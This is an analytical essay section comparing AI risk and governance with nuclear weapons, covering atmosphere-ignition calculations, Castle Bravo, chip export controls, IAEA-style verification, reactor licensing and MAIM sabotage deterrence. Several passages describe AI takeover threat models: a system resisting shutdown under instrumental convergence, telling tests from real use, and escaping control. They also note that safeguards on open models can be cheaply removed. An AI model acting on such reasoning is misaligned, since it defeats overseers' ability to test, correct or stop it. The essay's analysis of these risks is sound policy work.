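Loss of control has no nuclear counterpart, because a warhead doesn't pursue goals. The usual argument for this danger is theoretical and doesn't rest on observations of a superintelligence. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces it to two claims. According to the orthogonality thesis, a system's intelligence does not determine its goals, so a very intelligent system could have terrible ones. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, a superintelligence would try to preserve itself and remove obstacles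 whatever its goal was. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a superintelligence told to make as many paper clips as possible works out that people might switch it off, and that their bodies contain atoms it could use.

Governments have long refrained from using nuclear weapons in war, which gives some hope that they would also refrain from using AI to attack other countries. This record is no reason for hope about an AI system that acts against everyone's intentions, because nobody would have decided to cause the harm.

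### Would the first explosion burn the atmosphere?

The Manhattan Project's scientists did once consider a catastrophe that nobody would have chosen. In 1942 about eight physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss the bomb's design. One of them, Edward Teller, was already interested in a hydrogen bomb, in which an atomic explosion would set off fusion (the joining of light nuclei) in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. He asked whether an atomic explosion could also set off fusion in the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can turn into other elements, such as carbon and oxygen, and release energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough to repeat the process, the reaction could spread around the world.

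Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, described what followed in a 1991 interview that Horgan printed in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Oppenheimer called it a terrible possibility and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe sat down to calculate whether two nitrogen nuclei could penetrate each other and found it "just incredibly unlikely". Teller was soon convinced, and so was Oppenheimer when he came back. At Los Alamos, Teller asked the physicist Emil Konopinski to study the problem more carefully.

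Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the argument in August 1946 as Los Alamos report LA-602. For the reaction to spread, each newly heated region of air must gain more energy from fusion than it loses. The main loss comes from electrons, which take up energy from the hot nuclei and radiate it away. Air is so transparent to this radiation that the energy escapes. The three physicists calculated both rates over a range of temperatures and called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor. If it fell below one, the reaction could spread.

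Where they didn't know a quantity, they chose a value that exaggerated the danger. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, for example, so they based one estimate on the full size of the nuclei and assumed that every hit caused a reaction. The safety factor still stayed above one at every temperature, though it shrank when the air was extremely hot, which they found disquieting. But a bomb would have had to burn up more than a thousand tonnes of material, without wasting any energy, to heat a large enough ball of air that far. Even so, they could not exclude "some other less simple mode of burning", and they wanted further work because the argument was complex and had too little experimental evidence behind it.

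The probability given in many retellings comes from Compton. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck interviewed him and reported that he had approved the test after calculating the odds of catastrophe at slightly less than one in three million. Other versions give three in a million, which is nine times as high. Buck also quoted him as saying it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. When the physicist H. C. Dudley revived the story in 1975, Bethe answered that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was "no chance whatever" of igniting the atmosphere. In the 1991 interview, Bethe added that Compton had seen neither his calculations nor Konopinski's much better ones.

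Bethe had the stronger argument on the physics. LA-602 compares two rates of energy and produces no probability, so it is hard to see what calculation could have given Compton his figure. But the physicists might have made a mistake or left something out, and the chance of that can't be calculated from the physics of nitrogen. If Compton did set a limit, he was dealing with how sure people should be of their own reasoning before they stake everyone's lives on it, a problem that Bethe, being certain, passed over.

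German leaders heard a similar worry. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes an account in which Hitler was "plainly not delighted" that the earth under his rule might become a glowing star. His physicists could not promise to keep a chain reaction under control. But this fear was not the main reason Germany gave up on the bomb.

By July 1945 the scientists in New Mexico were joking about the danger. Before the first test, Trinity, Enrico Fermi offered bets on whether the bomb would set the atmosphere on fire. Bethe worried only that the bomb would fizzle because of a part he had helped to design. The test showed within seconds that a bomb of that size would not ignite the atmosphere, as the theory had predicted. James Conant, one of the project's leaders, was so stunned by the length of the flash that he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught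 fire. For bigger bombs people had to rely on theory, and in 1979 two physicists at the Livermore laboratory in California calculated that no explosion could set off a spreading reaction in the earth's air or oceans.

### Why AI has no Trinity test

The physicists' conduct suggests that AI developers who suspect their work could kill everyone should investigate before they go ahead, and should assume the worst wherever they lack knowledge. It is much less clear that they would get an answer. The physicists could list the possible reactions and compare two rates because they already understood the forces between nuclei very well. Nobody has an equation for predicting whether an AI system will stay under control. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls what happens inside such systems "fiendishly complex".

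Developers also lack an experiment that would settle the question. At Trinity, the feared event would either happen within moments or not at all. A model that behaves well during a month of testing could behave badly later, when it has different instructions, more access to other computers or millions of users. It may be able to tell a test from real use, which is part of what researchers call situational awareness. A good result also applies only to the model tested, and a new one usually follows within months. If a system is capable of escaping human control, the first realistic test could cause the disaster.

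One can reply that AI developers can test in steps, whereas the physicists had to go straight from theory to a full-scale test because they could not ignite only a small part of the atmosphere. An AI company can build a slightly stronger model, look for dangerous abilities or signs of disobedience, and stop if it finds them. Klyman and Piliero want governments to consider requiring rigorous risk assessments in secure facilities before a company deploys an advanced system, much as they do for dangerous biological research. Testing in steps can't prove that a system is safe, but it can give early evidence as long as the danger grows gradually and weak models fail in the same ways as strong ones.

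The Castle Bravo test of 1954 is a reason to doubt that proviso. The United States had been exploding nuclear devices for nearly nine years when it tested a hydrogen bomb on Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The bomb's designers expected a yield of 6 megatons, but it was 15. The excess alone was about 600 times the Hiroshima explosion, according to a talk on superintelligence by the physicist Michael Nielsen (Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*). The designers thought that only one of the bomb's two forms of lithium, lithium-6, would contribute to the explosion. They expected the other, lithium-7, to be inert, but it turned into tritium, another fuel for fusion. Fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation and killed some of them, though the number of deaths is disputed.

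Nielsen is glad that the physicists were wrong about the lithium and not about the nitrogen, but this may not have been only luck. In LA-602 they exaggerated the dangers they could not measure, whereas Bravo's designers assumed that a reaction they understood poorly would not happen. AI companies may easily make the same mistake as Bravo's designers, because a tester who finds no sign of a dangerous ability is tempted to conclude that the model doesn't have it.

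But the United States survived its mistake at Bikini and could correct its calculations. Testing AI in steps is reasonable if people can likewise survive AI's surprises and correct their mistakes. It would fail if a surprise took away their ability to make corrections.

### Nuclear war or nuclear winter

Comparing AI to an explosion also suggests that its harm will be sudden. The commentary from Stanford's CISAC that likens AI to nuclear winter traces this picture to the early Cold War, when people thought mainly of an attack's immediate effects. In the 1980s, scientists argued that a nuclear winter could ruin harvests and starve people in countries that no bomb had hit. The commentary compares this uncertain chain of effects to the distrust and polarisation that AI is already spreading. It also warns that all-or-nothing thinking drove some of the most dangerous parts of the nuclear arms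 race.

The comparison with nuclear winter fits how distrust and polarisation spread better than how they start. A nuclear winter would follow a war that everyone would notice and a few leaders could prevent, whereas distrust and polarisation don't begin with any such event.

Kasirzadeh distinguishes more generally between decisive and accumulative AI risks. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. An accumulative risk builds up through many less severe disruptions, which slowly weaken a society's resilience until a shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. Her examples of these disruptions include misinformation, biased automated decisions, loss of privacy and economic instability. She compares the process to climate change and to the build-up of nuclear arsenals, in which each additional weapon raises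 the danger only slightly. Nuclear history therefore includes both patterns, and people who use it to argue that AI's danger must be sudden are relying on only one of them.

Kasirzadeh's hardest claim to establish is that the collapse would be permanent. Societies have recovered from propaganda, economic crises and failed institutions many times. She answers that the disruptions would interact and weaken the whole system on which recovery depends. This is plausible but still a hypothesis, and she leaves open where the critical threshold would lie.

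If she is even partly right, concerns about extinction and concerns about social harm are harder to separate than many people assume. Geoffrey Hinton separated them in 2023, when he said that his worries were different from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not think "existentially serious". The accumulative hypothesis also counts against the assumption, encouraged by the nuclear analogy, that people are safe until something unmistakable happens.

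### A weapon or an enabling technology?

Many critics reject the whole comparison, arguing that AI is not a weapon. Patel made this objection during a dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The department had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which threatened its business with defence contractors. The technology analyst Ben Thompson argued that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, the government would have had every incentive to destroy the company.

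Patel agrees with Thompson about nuclear weapons but not about AI. He thinks AI is closer to industrialisation than to a bomb, because it has thousands of uses and a bomb has only one. Thompson's reasoning would have justified governments seizing any factory during the Industrial Revolution, because industry also made new weapons possible, including chemical weapons and eventually the nuclear bomb. Free societies restricted those weapons and left most of industry alone. Patel would treat AI the same way, banning destructive uses such as cyberattacks and outlawing its abuse by governments. He also points out that several companies can build frontier models, so a government that can't reach a deal with one can go to another.

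The AI Frontiers article on non-proliferation likewise calls a policy based on the nuclear analogy conceptually flawed, because AI is a general-purpose technology. The business scholar Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026) disagrees, arguing in Foreign Policy that AI is better compared with nuclear weapons than with the Industrial Revolution. He cites AI's systemic risks, its need for coordination, and its early years of brinkmanship, market speculation and inadequate institutions. Most of this doesn't answer Patel, since the railway age also had plenty of speculation and weak institutions.

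A better answer is that a general-purpose technology can contain abilities that work like weapons. Patel doesn't dispute this, and mentions superhuman hackers and bioweapons researchers as things people expect from AI. Nielsen thinks the helpful and harmful abilities can't be separated, because the understanding needed to improve a system can often be used to do harm. Quantum mechanics made both semiconductors and nuclear weapons possible. Gene therapy uses modified viruses, so AI that helps researchers design better therapies may also help someone design a dangerous virus. A model that finds a flaw in a program can help the owner fix it or an intruder break in.

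The evidence that AI makes biological weapons easier to build is mixed. Nielsen cites a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, which found that retraining an openly released language model to be far more helpful with pandemic agents cost only a few hundred dollars. This is strong evidence that safeguards on open models are easy to remove, but weaker evidence that many people could now make a biological weapon, which takes laboratory skill as well as information. Nielsen also finds experts sharply divided over whether AI will be able to design viruses from scratch. When Klyman and Piliero compared AI with nuclear weapons in 2024, one difference they listed was that AI had not yet caused mass deaths.

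If AI does have weapon-like abilities, Patel's proposal depends on whether banning harmful uses is enough. A ban works if the authorities can catch most offenders and society can survive the rest. Bostrom (2019) imagined a world in which physicists had found an easy way to make nuclear weapons. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, thinks people could not have ruled out such a discovery in advance. The main obstacle to making a bomb is the scarce nuclear material, not the energy, which for a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000 as electricity. Without that obstacle, a law against blowing up cities would have protected very few people, because it would have failed if even a handful of people broke it.

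In Patel's own historical example, governments banned the use of nuclear weapons and also controlled uranium and plutonium, without taking over the rest of industry. So the objection that AI is an enabling technology doesn't refute the claim that it could be as dangerous as the bomb, since a technology can have thousands of good uses and still have a few that destroy cities. It is a stronger objection to the idea that governments could control AI as they controlled the bomb. A country can have nuclear power without enriching uranium to bomb grade, but Klyman and Piliero find no comparable dividing line in AI, where the system that helps a chemist find a drug could help a terrorist find a poison.

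Restraint also requires people to give up much more with AI than with atomic bombs, because AI has everyday benefits and ordinary people lose nothing when bombs stay in storage. Such benefits can delay action against harm. Nielsen recalls that critics of asbestos and leaded petrol had little influence at first, because the advantages seemed so large and the harms were easy to dispute.

### Does the threat of retaliation restrain anyone?

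In October 1945 Teller wrote to Fermi that the danger of a hydrogen bomb "does not lie in physical nature but in human behavior". Since the late 1950s, nuclear powers have relied on threats to influence that behaviour. Mutual assured destruction depends on both sides having nuclear weapons that can survive a first strike, as Pimpale explains in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). The threat of retaliation works best when the victim knows who attacked and the attacker has a lot to lose.

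A government that used AI to attack another might face the same threat of retaliation. That threat would do little to deter a criminal who expected to remain anonymous, and even less to deter the people Bostrom calls "the apocalyptic residual", who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Accidents can't be deterred. A system that had escaped human control might well act to avoid being shut down, but by then people could no longer carry out a threat to shut it down. The threat of sabotage that Hendrycks and his colleagues describe would apply earlier, before anyone had built such a system.

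The long peace between nuclear powers therefore offers little reassurance about most of the dangers people ascribe to AI. The threat of retaliation has not been a complete safeguard even against nuclear war. Nielsen counts at least two occasions when a single person prevented a full-scale nuclear exchange. Those people were Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer who opposed firing a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

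AI could weaken this safeguard. Pimpale argues that a country with a large lead in AI might become able to disarm a nuclear rival without suffering devastating retaliation. A rival that feared such an attack might prepare to launch its own missiles at the first warning, which would give an officer in Petrov's position less time to decide whether the warning was false.

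## Could the controls used on nuclear technology work for AI?

Governments have always used more than deterrence to contain nuclear weapons. They restrict the supply of bomb material, send inspectors to account for it and license the plants that use it. Each control depends on particular facts about nuclear technology, such as the difficulty of enriching uranium, and can work for AI only where something similar is true of AI.

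### Chips in place of uranium

Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains the chain reaction in a bomb. Raising that share requires an enrichment plant. Plutonium, the alternative, requires a reactor and a chemical plant to separate it from the used fuel. Few states have such plants. Governments also know roughly how much material a weapon requires. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that the IAEA counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as enough for one weapon. Critics think that half or even an eighth of that could be enough.

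Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want governments to handle advanced AI chips much as they handle enriched uranium. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains why the supply chain makes this plausible. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. Nobody could build a secret factory for such chips today, so governments could record every new chip as it left the production line.

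Chips are in some ways easier to account for than uranium. A plant that handles uranium as gas or powder always loses a little in its pipes and filters, so its records never exactly match the amount it holds. A chip is a solid object with a serial number, and advanced chips also contain a secret cryptographic key that identifies them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. That is a good start for an inventory, but a million chips would be enough for a very large hidden project.

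Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a comment for the London think tank Chatham House, object that inspectors can detect even the tiniest traces of bomb materials, whereas AI is essentially software. A finished model is software, but a large data centre gives off a lot of heat. Researchers measure such sites in H100s, after a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and has cooling towers that look unusual on such a small building. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed the four below it. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment like a hospital's, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

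Smaller amounts of compute are also becoming worth hiding, because better training methods keep reducing how much a dangerous model needs. Physics limits how little plutonium a bomb can use, but nobody knows of such a limit for compute. Proposed treaties would cap a training run at anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold range. The strictest proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten compare comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Its draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would monitor any cluster larger than 16 H100s. The satellite test succeeded only with clusters more than 600 times that size, so the coalition would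 have to rely on sales records and informers to find the small ones.

### Copying, efficiency and distillation

A thief who takes enriched uranium gets a fixed amount, and the owner can notice the loss, but someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place and can make as many more copies as they like. Controls on chips can therefore restrict the training of a model and the number of copies people can run, but not who has the weights.

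Better methods also reduce the number of chips a developer needs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the new techniques behind Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those techniques with fewer than eight H100 chips, too few for anyone to detect reliably. Chip controls would therefore not stop this research, but they would slow it, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and a developer still needs a big cluster to find out which are worth using.

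Distillation is a third way around the control. A developer puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. This requires only an ordinary customer account, and the developer doesn't have to steal the model's files. In early 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Uranium has no equivalent, because a country cannot produce enriched uranium from information alone.

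The progress of open-weight models, which anyone can download, shows roughly how long chip controls can delay a rival. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, yet the best open-weight models in 2026 are Chinese and trail the best models with secret weights by only some months. By comparison, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did, even though Soviet spies had obtained the design.

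This comparison may understate the effect of the controls. It covers only models that the public can use, and the leading companies have stronger ones they have not released. A country short of chips also can't run as many copies of a model, even a good one. But governments that hope to stop others from gaining a dangerous ability should plan on having only months before others develop it, unless the developers who reach it first keep their weights secret and prevent distillation.

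The AI Frontiers article on non-proliferation concludes that AI has no input comparable to plutonium. It describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others can't get elsewhere. Smugglers already bring advanced chips into China, and Chinese companies have a strong incentive to learn to make their own. On this view, export controls give a country time before others catch up, and the important question is how it uses that time.

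Defenders of chip controls make a more modest claim. According to Hatz, their proposals borrow only the idea of finding a scarce input and governing AI through it. One example is "Chips for Peace", named after President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace". Its members would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits widely and jointly restrict supplies to countries outside the arrangement. These proposals require that the most ambitious training takes a great many chips and that governments can influence who gets that many, but chips need not be as scarce as plutonium.

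This reply answers the objection about smuggling. AI Frontiers itself points out that a country's first nuclear weapon changes its position at once, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its quality. If so, a nuclear regime that lets through enough material for one bomb has failed badly, but a chip regime that lets through a few per cent of the world's chips has only given someone a smaller cluster. The reply does not address copying, because once a model is public, the scarcity of the chips that trained it no longer helps.

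### How the IAEA accounts for uranium

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, each state without nuclear weapons must tell the IAEA how much nuclear material it has and where. Plant operators record what arrives, what leaves and what remains in each area. Inspectors then compare these records with the material itself. They count containers, tip them to judge the weight, measure radiation and send samples to laboratories. If material will stay in storage, they seal the containers and point cameras at them so they don't have to count everything again. They usually visit every month, every three months or once a year, depending on how quickly a state could turn the material into a bomb. They also make random visits, with at least 24 hours' notice.

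A state could cheat by emptying a few containers or by taking a little from many, so inspectors check many containers roughly and a random sample precisely. If a state has tampered with 5 per cent of the containers, a random sample of 45 has about a 90 per cent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁴⁵). The same sample size is enough whether the plant has a thousand containers or a million. For the most sensitive material, the IAEA aims for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detection.

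This method can fail completely if a state has an undeclared site. Iraq nearly made a bomb at secret sites around 1990 while inspectors were checking the declared ones. The IAEA then negotiated stronger agreements, called Additional Protocols, that let inspectors visit almost any location. It still learns of most suspicious sites from national intelligence agencies. Baker finds no known major failure of the strengthened system, although few states are known to have tried to cheat it. The IAEA's verification work cost about $150 million in 2022.

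The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks promises that states have already made. When it finds a serious breach, it reports to the United Nations Security Council, and governments decide whether to act. An AI inspectorate would likewise need an agreement to check and governments willing to enforce it. People who want an "IAEA for AI", among them Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the leaders of OpenAI, sometimes overlook these limits.

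### Finding the chips

The arithmetic of sampling works just as well for chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) looks for ways the United States could start checking, within about a year, that exported chips stay where they should. One is to pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. If 5 per cent of an owner's chips had gone to a forbidden country, 45 requests would have a 90 per cent chance of revealing it. If only 1 per cent had gone, the same chance would require about 230 requests. The burden would be small, since data centres already remove chips that fail.

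The calculation assumes that inspectors can recognise a fake. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected to Super Micro, a maker of AI servers, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, inspectors saw dummy servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers in place of machines that had already gone to China. Turning the machines on would have exposed the trick, though a radiation detector would not have. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment works, and a running chip can also prove its identity with its secret key.

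A trusted server could also check a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds can be at most 300 kilometres away. An owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem more distant. Making it seem closer is harder, but possible if the inspectors have assumed ordinary network speeds and the owner has an unusually fast line. The method also fails if someone extracts the chip's key and uses it to reply from another machine, and it can't track chips while they are in a crate. It would be cheap, at less than $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Nvidia is developing its own version. In March 2026, a committee of the House of Representatives unanimously passed a bill that would require some form of location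 check on exported chips.

### Checking what the chips compute

Inspectors would need to check what AI chips are used for as well as where they are, because a data centre can train a forbidden model without moving any chips. Checking their use is harder than checking their location. Uranium is simpler to monitor because nobody can make a bomb from it while it stays in a sealed container.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes ways to check a developer's account of how it trained a model. In one, the developer declares what it trained and hands over the code, the data and copies of the model's weights saved during training. The inspector picks a random stretch of training between two saved copies, repeats the declared work from the earlier copy and checks whether the result matches the later one. This would take place on secure computers, so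 that the inspector could confirm the match without taking away a copy of the model.

The inspector must also make sure that the developer has declared every job, using a method that resembles nuclear bookkeeping. Ten thousand chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the declared jobs account for 6 million, the developer must show that the chips were idle for the remaining 1.2 million. Power meters can help, because a busy chip uses more electricity than an idle one. But a developer might declare a program that appears to need more chip time than it does, and use the spare time for something else. Baker and colleagues list detecting such tricks among the unsolved research problems.

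Some researchers think states could eventually have six largely independent kinds of assurance: security features inside chips, devices that record traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The methods that depend on people could start soon, but a determined state could probably get around the technical ones until they improve. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) comes to a similar view after sorting 20 mechanisms by readiness. The mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as meters on the chip, proofs of training and hardware off-switches, are still at the research stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) is one example of the continuing research. It aims to record all the data that enters and leaves a cluster, even when the two sides trust none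 of the same processors.

Even perfect verification would show only that a developer had followed the rules, not that the rules prevented dangerous models. Limiting the number of operations in a training run may or may not prevent a dangerous model, whereas plutonium bombs can't be made without plutonium. Baker and colleagues treat whether the rules work as a separate problem, and it has no close parallel in the IAEA's work.

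### Inspectors inside the companies

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies called on the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the call. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies want neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and bind them all at once, because a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to less cautious rivals.

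AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that governments need not wait for better technology. American and Chinese inspectors could work inside the other country's AI companies, where they could question employees and read internal messages, code and records of computing jobs. Companies already log most of this for their own purposes. Inspectors could then enforce detailed rules, such as a ban on AI systems that design their successors without human involvement. To find projects outside the known companies, governments would compare chip makers' production and sales records with the chips the companies had declared.

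This proposal has a better nuclear precedent than the IAEA, which mostly inspects states that have no nuclear weapons. The United States and China lead in AI, so an agreement between them would be more like the US-Soviet missile treaties. Under those treaties, each side allowed the other 10 to 28 inspections a year. At a few missile factories, teams of 30 foreign monitors lived nearby and checked every vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. Few people would have expected this in the early 1970s, when the Soviet Union rejected all inspections for fear of spying.

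Inspecting an AI company's code gives away more than counting warheads does, because the inspector learns how to build the company's models. AI Frontiers replies that states can easily steal these secrets anyway, through bribed employees or cyberattacks. That may well be true, but it will not persuade a government that believes its companies are ahead and hopes to improve their security. The discreet technical methods would avoid this problem, but they don't yet work well enough to catch a skilled cheat, so for now governments would have to choose between them and inspections that reveal a lot.

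In Baker's history, every one of the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of a weaker one. Inspectors had access to research reactors before all of a country's nuclear plants, and to medium-range missiles before long-range ones. This suggests that AI governance could begin with a modest system for checking exported chips, which could give governments practice and legal precedents. Such a system might also give them false confidence, as the early IAEA system did in Iraq.

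### Licensing a reactor and licensing a model

Nuclear power offers a different kind of model, because a government can license reactors without trusting any foreign power. To run a reactor, an American company must apply to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, list the possible accidents, such as a burst pipe or a loss of electricity, and show by calculation that the plant would contain them. The burden of proof is on the company, so if its evidence is inadequate, it can't run the reactor, even if the regulator hasn't shown that the reactor is dangerous.

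Applied to AI, this rule would reverse the usual position, in which a company may release a model unless someone has a legal reason to stop it. That is attractive when nobody knows how dangerous a model is, since ignorance would count against releasing it. But reactor engineers have accepted ways of meeting the burden of proof. They use their understanding of how fuel heats up, and records of how often pumps and valves fail, to estimate how often a reactor core would suffer serious damage. The Commission's benchmark is less than once in 10,000 years of operation. No AI developer can make a comparable estimate for loss of control. A regulator could demand one, which would in effect ban frontier models, or accept today's safety tests and grant licences on much weaker evidence. Either choice might be reasonable, but the nuclear rules don't settle which one a government should make.

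Critics of the nuclear analogy tend to prefer medicines as a model. Afina and Lewis suggest a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration, with staged release, audits and an assessment of direct and indirect effects. Drug makers also have to show that their products are safe before selling them, so this proposal keeps the most important part of nuclear licensing. It may suit AI better than the nuclear model because a trial can show that a drug is safe enough even if nobody fully understands how it works. But trials reveal common harms more readily than rare ones, and the worst fears about AI concern events that might happen only once.

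Inspection after licensing is easier to copy. The Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher cites them as a precedent for placing auditors inside AI companies. Nuclear operators also speak of a "safety culture", in which people at every level put safety ahead of output, admit mistakes and stop work when unsure. The term became common after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. Neither practice depends on the physics of uranium. Baker and colleagues cite reports that leading AI companies have broken safety commitments, silenced whistleblowers and rushed products out, which suggests that they would benefit from such a culture.

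Accident reporting rules would also transfer to AI. An American reactor operator must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of an emergency within an hour. According to Fortune, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected and contained an intrusion in 2026, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own internal testing. OpenAI might have noticed the connection sooner if it had been required to monitor its tests closely enough to meet a reporting deadline, though the deadline alone would not have helped it notice.

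Nuclear liability law makes the operator pay for an accident. Under the Vienna Convention of 1963, the operator is liable even if no one was careless, and must carry insurance or other financial security. In return, countries may cap the operator's liability, because a single accident could cost more than the operator is worth. In the United States, all reactor owners must contribute if the damage exceeds one owner's insurance, so each has a reason to care how the others behave.

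A government could apply the same rule to a company that runs a model on its own computers. The operator is harder to identify once thousands of people have downloaded and altered a model. Insurers would also have to price risks with very little experience. Liability is best suited to serious harm that society would survive, because it works by making a company expect to pay. It adds nothing against a disaster that would leave no company, court or surviving victims.

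### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and his co-authors Eric Schmidt (the former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (the founder of the data company Scale AI) call their version of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argue that rivals would have reason to fear a state's superintelligence project whether it succeeded or failed, because a state that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate them, and a state that lost control of it could destroy them. Rivals could detect such a project, because it would need huge data centres and be open to spying, and they could stop it, because a data centre is easier to disrupt than to defend. Hendrycks and his co-authors conclude that if every government knows all this, none will make an open bid for superintelligence.

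Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a ladder of responses that starts with spying and moves up to hidden tampering with training runs, then open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally missiles. To keep a crisis from escalating, they want rivals to make clear in advance what would provoke an attack, build data centres far from cities, and distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary consumer services.

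MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less closely than its name suggests. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, and its submarines could do so days later. Under MAIM, a government threatens to stop a rival's AI project before it succeeds, which works only if the government learns of the project in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) doubts that governments would. A rival buying many chips might be preparing a national cloud service, and attacking it could start a needless war. A rival might also make a breakthrough through better algorithms, with few visible signs. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. If progress were very fast, a project might succeed before spies could report on it. And because the spying needed to watch a project could also help steal it, each side would have reason to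 hide more.

It is also unclear what would justify an attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* finds the proposed red lines vague and hard to monitor. The use of AI in AI research is an obvious candidate, but companies are introducing it gradually, and satellites can't detect when it becomes intolerable. MIRI also questions whether sabotage could deny a rival progress. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that deterrence might slow AI down but is unlikely to stop it permanently. If developers learned to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

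Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that powerful states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, because they would not do nothing while a rival gained an overwhelming lead. On this view, governments can only choose between an improvised confrontation and one with agreed signals and limits. This is a good reason to prepare for such threats, but it doesn't show that the preparations would make the threats stable, which the critics dispute.

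Khoja has since helped to write the AI Frontiers proposal for inspectors inside companies, which would make detection more reliable. Inspectors could read a company's records instead of guessing its progress from the size of its buildings. If a government refused to admit them, its rivals could resort to sabotage or cut off supplies to its chip makers. The refusal itself could be the red line, and it would be much easier to recognise than a breakthrough.

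In this form, the proposal resembles attacks on suspected bomb programmes more than it resembles mutual assured destruction. In June 2025, for example, Israel and the United States attacked Iran's enrichment sites at Natanz and Fordow. Unlike Iran, however, both China and the United States could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Attacks can also drive a programme into secrecy. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq turned to a secret uranium enrichment programme, which IAEA inspectors missed. An AI developer that expected sabotage would have the same reason to divide its work among smaller sites, which are harder to find.

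### Which controls transfer

| Nuclear control | Does it transfer to AI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting the supply of bomb material | In part | Few firms make advanced chips, but better methods reduce the number needed. |
| Keeping the finished weapon from spreading | No, once the weights are public | Anyone can copy a model at almost no cost. |
| Counting declared material | Yes | Chips are solid objects with serial numbers and secret keys. |
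| Finding secret sites | In part | Large data centres are visible, but small ones look like ordinary buildings. |
| Checking that material has only peaceful uses | Not yet | A chip can do forbidden work without moving, and the technical checks are unfinished. |
| Making the operator prove safety before starting | In part | A government can impose the rule, but developers have no accepted way to prove that a model is safe. |
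| Resident inspectors, accident reports and safety culture | Yes | They depend on how people organise their work and not on physics. |
| Strict liability with compulsory insurance | In part | It suits models that a company runs itself, and survivable harm. |
| Deterrence | In part | States can threaten sabotage, but they may not detect a project in time or agree on what justifies an attack. |

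## What do industrialisation and climate policy show that the nuclear comparison misses?

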